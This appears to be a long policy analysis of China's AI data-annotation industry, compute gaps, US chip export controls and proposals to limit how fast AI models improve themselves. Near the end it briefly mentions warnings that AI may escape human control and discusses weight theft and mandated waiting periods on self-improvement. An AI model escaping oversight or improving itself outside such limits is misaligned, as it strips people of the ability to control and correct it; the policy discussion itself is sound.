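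Changsha's 2024 plan aimed for 2,500 TB of annotated data by 2026, but 吴 reports that Hunan province has already annotated 43,800 TB through the base. Either the target was far too low or officials now count differently.

Revenue is even harder to determine. In March 2025 the seven bases together claimed 8.3 billion yuan of "related" output, and by August 2026 Changsha alone was claiming over 12 billion. One estimate for the whole annotation industry is 80 billion yuan in 2023 (环球网's *国家首次系统谋划 这一新兴产业年均复合增长率将超20%*). Another estimate, for the Chinese market for AI training datasets, is 12.3 billion yuan in 2025 (环球网's *推动模数共振,国家数据局提出加大对行业高质量数据集投入* (2026)). These figures can't all cover the same thing, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

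The agency that runs the programme also publishes most of its results. USCC's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how Beijing cancelled official economic series and banned unflattering private estimates. Outsiders therefore have little to check the annotation figures against, but that doesn't make the figures false. The headcount is probably the most useful figure, though it may include part-time workers.

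### What annotators do

Traditional annotators draw boxes around cars and pedestrians, transcribe speech, or mark objects in three-dimensional laser scans. Language models need other kinds of work. For fine-tuning, annotators write questions along with good answers. They also compare answers that a model has written, and the lab uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that:

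probability that a person prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would prefer A. It can grade millions of answers that nobody has read. But it also learns the annotators' mistakes, so a lab that wants good medical answers needs annotators who know medicine.

Other annotators build tasks for reinforcement learning. For a coding task, they write the instructions, set up the files and software, and write a test that checks whether the model succeeded.

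To make data for robots, a person steers a robot arm by remote control while it records camera images, joint positions and forces. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *高质量数据集需求清单*, a list of datasets wanted in Beijing, includes recordings of robot hands that have at least 30 readings a second and come from sensors synchronised to within 16 milliseconds. The bureau's later list, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), starts with first-person video of people handling objects.

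Some annotators also enforce political rules. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a draft standard translated by CSET, covers safety in annotating data for generative AI, and its idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Companies need this work to offer a chatbot in China, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

### Pay and student labour

In March 2025, the data-annotation bases' output was about 143,000 yuan ($20,000) a year per annotator, which is a rough ceiling on pay. Annotators must earn much less, because that sum also covers rent, software and profit, and it includes "related" business. By comparison, a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns 143,000 yuan in about two months.

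The news site Rest of World reported in September 2023 that vocational schools were sending students to annotation companies as interns, where they did monotonous work for low pay, and that students needed the internships to graduate. The report predates the national bases, and conditions may have changed since. But Haikou's draft policy offered rewards to colleges that supply annotation companies with interns, provided enough of the interns stay on, so student labour has at least some official support.

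The government wants a more skilled workforce. Baidu has assembled an annotation team whose members all have at least a bachelor's degree, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院). The city of Changsha has more than 830,000 students and says it has trained 25,000 people for the industry. The manager of an Anhui company told Wu (吴) that the company had come to Changsha because it had plenty of orders but not enough skilled people.

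### What models have taken over

Models now do much of the routine work. Cai Li, who chairs an annotation company in Changsha, told 吴 that AI can do most basic box-drawing by itself, and that the company's own labelling software had raised efficiency by 30%. If that means 30% more output per hour, each item takes only 23% less time, so people must still spend most of their time on checking or on work other than drawing boxes.

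The change is bigger for language models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology credits DeepSeek's R1 with reducing demand for traditional annotation, because DeepSeek generated and filtered much of the model's training data automatically. About three-quarters of R1's 800,000 training examples were reasoning problems. A program can often check the answers to these, so a lab can produce more of them with computing power instead of human annotators.

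Expert judgement is harder to replace. A transcript of comments by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked in July 2026 (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). In the version 吴 quotes, Liang told investors that half of the company's core researchers were taking part in data annotation.

The Chinese press took DeepSeek's use of top researchers for annotation as proof that annotation matters, and for frontier models it clearly does. But the practice also suggests that the annotators in Changsha or Datong can't do the annotation DeepSeek needs most. A company with so few top researchers would hardly give them this work if it could hire others to do it equally well.

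### What American labs pay for

American labs spend heavily on expert data. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on data, including human experts and practice environments, and $8 billion in 2030. It also reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments within a year. OpenAI's expected $1 billion was close to the $1.2 billion of related output that China's seven data-annotation bases together claimed in March 2025.

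Much of this money goes to specialists. Mercor, which recruits experts for American labs, said in October 2025 that it had over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Chinese experts usually cost less, so the gap in work done is smaller than the gap in spending.

### Can cheap experts make up for missing chips?

The strongest argument for the importance of China's annotation workforce is that experts matter most where no program can check the answer. A test can show whether code runs, but a person has to judge whether a diagnosis is well reasoned or an experiment is worth the compute. China has many doctors, lawyers and engineers who would do this work for less pay than Americans, and a government that can organise them. The April draft called for a national system to certify and register expert annotators. If the next big gains come from expert feedback, China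 could improve its models without more chips.

Suppose a lab wants a million expert tasks that each take three hours to write. That is 3 million hours, or a year's work for 1,500 people. It would cost $255 million at Mercor's rate, or $85 million if Chinese experts charge a third as much. The $170 million saved would buy about 4,000 to 7,000 H200s, or roughly 0.1% of the compute Chinese developers already have. Chinese experts would matter much more if American labs couldn't find enough experts at any price, but Mercor alone has 20 times the 1,500 people needed.

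A lab also needs chips to use the tasks. If a model tries each one 64 times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 1.3 trillion tokens. At the rates estimated earlier, that would take OpenAI about three hours and a lab with a tenth of its compute more than a day. Both can do one such run, but the smaller lab can't repeat it as often with different settings.

Experts may be more valuable as a backup. If American companies managed to stop distillation, these experts could write some of the answers that Chinese labs now get from American models. But an annotator has to be better than the Chinese lab's own model to teach it anything, and fewer people are each year.

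The most useful experts for automating AI research are AI researchers, because they can judge which experiment to run next. Grading a model's ideas takes time away from their own research, though this may be worthwhile if the model learns to choose experiments well. The 140,000 people at the data-annotation bases can't replace them in this work.

### Robots, factories and the state

A large workforce could give China a real lead in robotics. Text about picking up a cup is easy to find, but recordings of the forces involved are hard to find, and somebody has to make them in real time. If a tenth of the annotators in the seven cities each recorded four usable hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 14 million hours a year. The American company Generalist said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 robot model on 270,000 hours. China would need thousands of robots for this,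 or just cameras if first-person video turns out to be good enough. Simulation, which the April draft also supports, may eventually replace some of the recordings.

Chinese factories have data that foreign labs can't easily get. Xinyu's lithium industry produces over 50 million electrochemical records a year, according to 凤凰网, and the city's steelworks record each stage from smelting to inspection. Engineers who label such data can train models to spot defects or adjust a furnace. These models are usually much smaller than a frontier language model, so export controls on the best chips are less of an obstacle.

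The same is true of many government uses. The Jamestown Foundation's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026) describes plans to combine different agencies' data for training AI, and to use the datasets to strengthen public security and the social credit system, which rates the trustworthiness of people and companies. Well-labelled data about Chinese citizens is more useful for matching records or recognising faces than a model that can do AI research.

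## Does automation make export controls matter more, and for how long?

Automation makes export controls matter more. The effect is moderate if ideas keep spreading between the two countries and large if that stops. How long the effect lasts depends mainly on when Chinese factories can make good AI chips in large numbers, which most forecasts put in the 2030s.

### The amplification argument

The argument has four premises:

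1. AI does a growing share of research labour. AI runs on chips, so a country with more chips has more research labour.
2. More research labour and more experiments lead to better algorithms and models.
3. The better models do the next round of research.
4. Rivals can't copy the results quickly.

If all four are true, a gap in compute produces a gap in AI that keeps growing. Anthropic argued this in its May 2026 policy paper, writing that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

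The first premise makes controls more effective even without compounding. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise America's lead in accessible compute in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. The table uses the earlier formula, with compute and labour weighted equally and three times as many researchers in China.

| Share of research labour that AI does | Research lead if compute is 6 to 1 | Research lead if compute is 12 to 1 | Gain from strict enforcement |
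|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 41% |
| Half | 2.9 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | 68% |
| All | 6 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 100% |

### How long a lead could controls bring?

Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation, but gives no calculation. IFP puts the best case at over two years. It starts from today's lead of about eight months, adds seven for countering distillation, and adds "several months" for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. It thinks those controls could raise the US compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold.

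IFP's arithmetic works if effective compute grows 20-fold a year, as estimated earlier. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the gap is worth about nine months, which brings the total to 24 months. But seven months is probably too much for distillation, so two years is a best case. IFP's total also doesn't depend on automated research. It is roughly the lead America would have if AI kept improving at its recent rate.

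The AI Futures Project made a stronger claim in 2025. It thought enforcement of export controls would decide whether America had a slight lead in 2027 that faded to almost nothing by 2030, or a strong lead that lasted until 2035 and beyond.

Anthropic gains commercially from the tighter export controls it recommends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, which it has since done. Controls hold back its Chinese competitors and, while chips are scarce, leave more of them for American labs. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China. IFP and the AI Futures Project also want tighter controls, though they don't sell models or chips.

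Anthropic's May paper attributes most of the historical gains in AI capability to using more compute, but Kaplan's December post for the company credits algorithms, which weakens part of Anthropic's case. The amplification argument then holds only if the algorithms themselves come largely from compute, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest.

### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang disagrees with almost all of this. In Rhodium's account, he sees recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI, and thinks tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. He was back in charge of Nvidia by early December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

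Huang may be right about the pace. IFP accepts that even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, because of compute bottlenecks and diminishing returns. But AI systems running on chips would still do the research in that case, so a country with twice the chips could do about twice as much of it. Slow progress weakens the argument mainly because it gives China more time to build chip factories.

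To the argument that export controls push China toward self-reliance, Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's own efforts. This shows that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have made a difference. Epoch AI thinks the controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, which exposes faults in Huawei's software and helps its engineers fix them.

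American Affairs goes further and argues that the American "choke point" strategy has already failed. It reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming for roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. That target is a poor measure of whether controls work, because a country can also become more self-sufficient by losing its imports. Suppose China uses 3 units of Chinese compute and 3 of American. If it loses 1.7 of the American units, its self-sufficiency rises from 50% to 70%, but its total compute falls by 28%.

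### Leaks and diminishing returns

The premise that rivals can't copy quickly is the weakest of the four. The AI Futures Project argued that China's talent couldn't give it a big lead in algorithms because companies constantly pick up each other's algorithms. But the same leaks would stop America's chips from giving America a big lead in algorithms. If every idea spread immediately, America would keep only its advantage in compute.

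In practice ideas spread after a delay. Suppose Chinese labs adopt every American algorithm six months late and have a tenth of the compute:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | China's algorithms are less efficient by | Gap in effective compute | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.4 times | 24 to 1 | about 13 months |
| 36-fold | 6 times | 60 to 1 | about 10 months |

When automation speeds up AI progress, China falls further behind in what its models can do, even though it is fewer months behind. Forecasts that measure the lead in months, like those from Anthropic and IFP, can therefore fail to show at all that the capability gap has grown.

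Secrecy could make the delay longer. It is hard to impose on human researchers, and the AI Futures Project says many would quit if a lab isolated them on a military base and took away their phones. Automated researchers won't quit, so secrecy gets easier as AI takes over more of the work. This is probably the main way automation could turn a steady American lead into a growing one.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, slow the growth of America's advantage and, if strong enough, stop it, as in the earlier growth model. Export controls would still determine how big the advantage is.

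### Stealing the finished model

Stealing a model's weights could quickly erase an advantage that took years of research to build. IFP expects foreign governments to make the weights of any model that can fully automate AI research a priority target, because they could use the model to train their own.

A Chinese lab that stole a model would still have to run it on its own chips. With a tenth of the American lab's compute, it could run only a tenth as many copies, and the American lab would start to pull ahead again. In the earlier example, where American algorithms improved sixfold a year and Chinese ones 1.8-fold, a year after the theft American algorithms would again be more than three times as efficient as Chinese ones. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, China steals both algorithms and finished models but never quite catches up.

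That reply works for research but not for hacking or weapons design, where even a few copies of a stolen model could do a lot of damage. Better security costs far less than American labs spend on chips. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large data centre built to run models securely.

### Does the frontier matter most?

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus so much on the best model. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* what a country is supposed to lead in, since America might have the model that solves the hardest maths problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who supports chip controls, also expects China to do best in applications. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that China's protected market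 and huge production capacity give it a scale that America can match only with its allies.

Anthropic partly agrees. It lists four areas of competition: having the best models, using AI at home, selling it abroad, and staying politically stable through the economic changes. It calls the first the most important because it drives the others, but accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker AI by putting it to use faster.

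How much export controls matter depends on what the AI is used for. In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months matters, because a defender with the better model can find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. With early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. IFP says AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months, so a model eight months ahead is about three times as capable at hacking. In a steelworks, a model that is eight months old may do just as well as a new one. Export controls therefore protect America's advantage in cybersecurity but do little to limit China's use of AI in factories, where small models are often enough.

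### What limits Chinese chipmaking

How long controls keep working depends on three problems in Chinese factories.

The first problem is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about a factor of two ahead through 2030, and doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced machines until after that.

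Yield, the share of chips that work, is the second. If defects are scattered at random over the silicon, then

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area of the chip in cm²)

Huawei reduced the area of each die from about 6.65 cm² in the 910C to about 4 cm² in the 950. At an illustrative but not unrealistic rate of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield would rise from 14% to 30%. The smaller dies waste less silicon, but each one does less computation.

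High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei would then depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT. SemiAnalysis said in September 2025 that the supply of processor dies would soon stop being the bottleneck, because SMIC's capacity for advanced chips was on course to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

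The forecasts differ a lot:

| Forecast | Year | Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei makes under 4% as much compute as Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, Chinese memory only | 2028 | About 1% |
| Epoch AI, with ten times as much smuggled memory as domestic | 2028 | About 11% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 2030 | 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, weak enforcement | Early 2030s | Significant numbers of home-made chips |
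| AI Futures Project, strong enforcement | Late 2030s | Independence in chips |

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is far more bullish. The consultancy expects Chinese memory makers to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 for ordinary memory and in 2028 for the newest high-bandwidth type. Yet its growth figures are similar to the estimates Epoch AI uses. Futurum has CXMT growing 20.6-fold in eleven quarters, while those estimates have CXMT's wafers for high-bandwidth memory growing 20-fold in three years. Epoch's result is still only 1% of Nvidia's output, because CXMT starts from very little and Nvidia is growing too. China could therefore stop needing foreign memory and still be far behind in compute.

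Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast automated researchers generate text. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's total bandwidth in 2028 will be 3.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei can also design chips to work around the memory shortage, as it did with the 950PR.

### Could AI speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up semiconductor research and development. China could then use automated engineers to raise chip yields and design better chipmaking machines, so the export controls would stop constraining it sooner.

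Automated engineers would still have to wait for the factory to make chips. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to turn a wafer into finished chips, so an engineer who needs to see those chips before the next change gets only two or three attempts a year. AI can make each attempt more productive, and some tests give results earlier, but it can't run the furnaces faster. TSMC and ASML can also use AI, and they may have access to better models.

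Even a large speed-up wouldn't help China much at first. If Chinese memory production ran a year ahead of Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2027, while Nvidia would make tens of millions. A similar gain would matter far more after 2030, when Chinese output might no longer be tiny.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group projects the two policies described earlier, looser rules and strict enforcement, to 2030. The ratios again compare compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

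| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rules | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

A ratio of 17 to 1 means China has about 6% as much compute as the United States, while 5 to 1 means 20% and 3 to 1 means 33%. Fast growth in Chinese production therefore adds about 14 percentage points by 2030, and looser rules add about as much.

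Suppose Huang is completely right about self-reliance, and strict enforcement is the only reason Chinese production grows fast. On these numbers, strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth and looser rules with slow growth both give America a 5 to 1 lead in 2030, but strict enforcement gives it a much bigger lead in 2027. The harm to America would come later, because China would then have a large chip industry that controls couldn't take away.

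Fast growth is far from certain, because it would require Chinese factories to supply about a seventh as much compute as is installed in America. Epoch AI's optimistic case has Huawei reaching a similar share of Nvidia's yearly output, but only when Huawei's output in 2030 is compared with Nvidia's in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers would add some compute.

Strict enforcement is also uncertain. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Depending on the chip model, that equals roughly 1.1 to 1.9 million H100s, or a quarter to two-fifths of the compute Chinese developers have. Their public evidence is trade data showing that servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more for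 the year. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check the total, but the prices are hard to explain unless the servers contain restricted chips.

Pressure on this trade has grown since November. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Enforcement doesn't need to cost much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's budget was about $200 million in 2025, and the AI Futures Project cited a proposal to improve chip enforcement for another $57 million.

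Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely pursue an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either.

### 2027, 2030 or 2035?

America gains most if AI can do all of AI research in 2027. No forecast has Chinese factories making enough chips by then, so the gap depends almost entirely on how many American chips China gets. Controls also work quickly at this stage because about 70% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, so a country that loses access to new chips soon falls behind. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to full automation by 2028.

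Projections of America's compute lead over China in 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1. Chinese labs would struggle to keep up at 17:1, even if they could use every published American idea. At 3:1, a Chinese national project could have more compute than the biggest American company, if China concentrated its chips in that project and America left its own spread across companies.

China could have the advantage by 2035. The AI Futures Project, which argues strongly for controls, said that China would be in a strong position if the rapid phase of AI progress came only in the 2030s. China would have its own chips by then unless enforcement had been tight for years, and it already has more electricity and factories than America. Huang's warning about self-reliance is most persuasive in this scenario, because America would have given up a decade of sales and influence before the contest was decided.

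The pace at which automation speeds up AI research matters as much as the date it starts. If automation sped up progress tenfold within 17 months, as in one of Chan and colleagues' calculations, a start in 2027 would mean that most of the speedup happened before Chinese chip production could grow rapidly. If the speedup took ten years, China could build its chip factories in the meantime. Rhodium Group calls the pace of this change the fundamental question, and nobody has good evidence on it yet.

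### Spending the lead on safety

Some people who want a big lead intend to use part of it to slow down. Amodei argued in September that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. According to Bauschard, Amodei also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turns the plan into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Parekh explains that a government agency could block a training run as well as a release if a model reached dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards.

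The speed limit is a waiting period before a lab may use a new model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days and has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

A lab that finishes a new model every six months would lose roughly four to six months a year to two waits of 60 to 90 days each. At that rate, an eight-month lead would last 16 to 24 months if Chinese labs kept their pace. That is the most time the lab could lose, because it can keep using its older models for research while it waits.

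Tighter controls could offset some of this. Strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, adding about 84 days to America's lead at the earlier growth rate, or roughly one waiting period. The gain would be larger if American algorithms stopped leaking. According to Rhodium, supporters similarly argue that if full self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, America can accept them only if something slows China too. Amodei therefore asks Congress to pass three bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The MATCH Act would extend controls on older lithography machines to all of China, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would write the chip restrictions into law. The third is the Chip Security Act, which IFP also supports.

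A bigger compute lead would also make a stricter plan workable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option to make American companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety research once AI can fully automate coding. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the project assumes that the safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5%, for an effective total of about 10%. If American labs had ten times China's compute, that 10% would equal all of China's compute. If they had five times as much, Chinese labs could match their capabilities research by using half of China's compute.

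### What critics say about slowing down

*America First* argues that if the United States is the only country that can produce a frontier model, it might be able to slow down without waiting for China. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Both arguments are stronger the more Chinese labs rely on American ones. If Chinese labs can keep improving on their own, they would reach the American level within months and then pass it.

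Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop, but calls Amodei's fear of Chinese dominance "more asserted than demonstrated". He also points out that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet assumes in his argument about China that AI will obey whichever government owns it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the underlying idea that whoever first builds human-level AI wins everything. If that idea is wrong, a one-year lead is useful but not decisive, and there is less reason to take risks for it.

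Others say safety rules cost so little that the trade-off barely exists, which may be true of tests and reports but not of waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's estimate that safety rules would add 1% to 2% to training costs, while export policy could move America's compute advantage anywhere from 1.7:1 to 30:1.

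The plan will also eventually need China's cooperation. China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's first essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing has little reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind. IFP and Anthropic reply that a bigger lead gives America more to bargain with. Talks have continued so far. The two countries set up a hotline for AI incidents in September and had a dialogue on AI risks planned for the same month.

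### How China could respond

Beijing will most likely respond by continuing to build its own chip industry, which Rhodium expects it to do whatever Washington does. It can also put more of its compute into one national project, and a compute shortage would give it more reason to do so.

China could also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need, and it could do so again. The greatest danger is a conflict over Taiwan. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. A bigger American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. Nearly all of America's new AI chips pass through Taiwan, so a war would hurt American labs badly, while Huawei gets more and more of its chips from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

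Chinese companies will also look for gaps in the rules. For example, Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.
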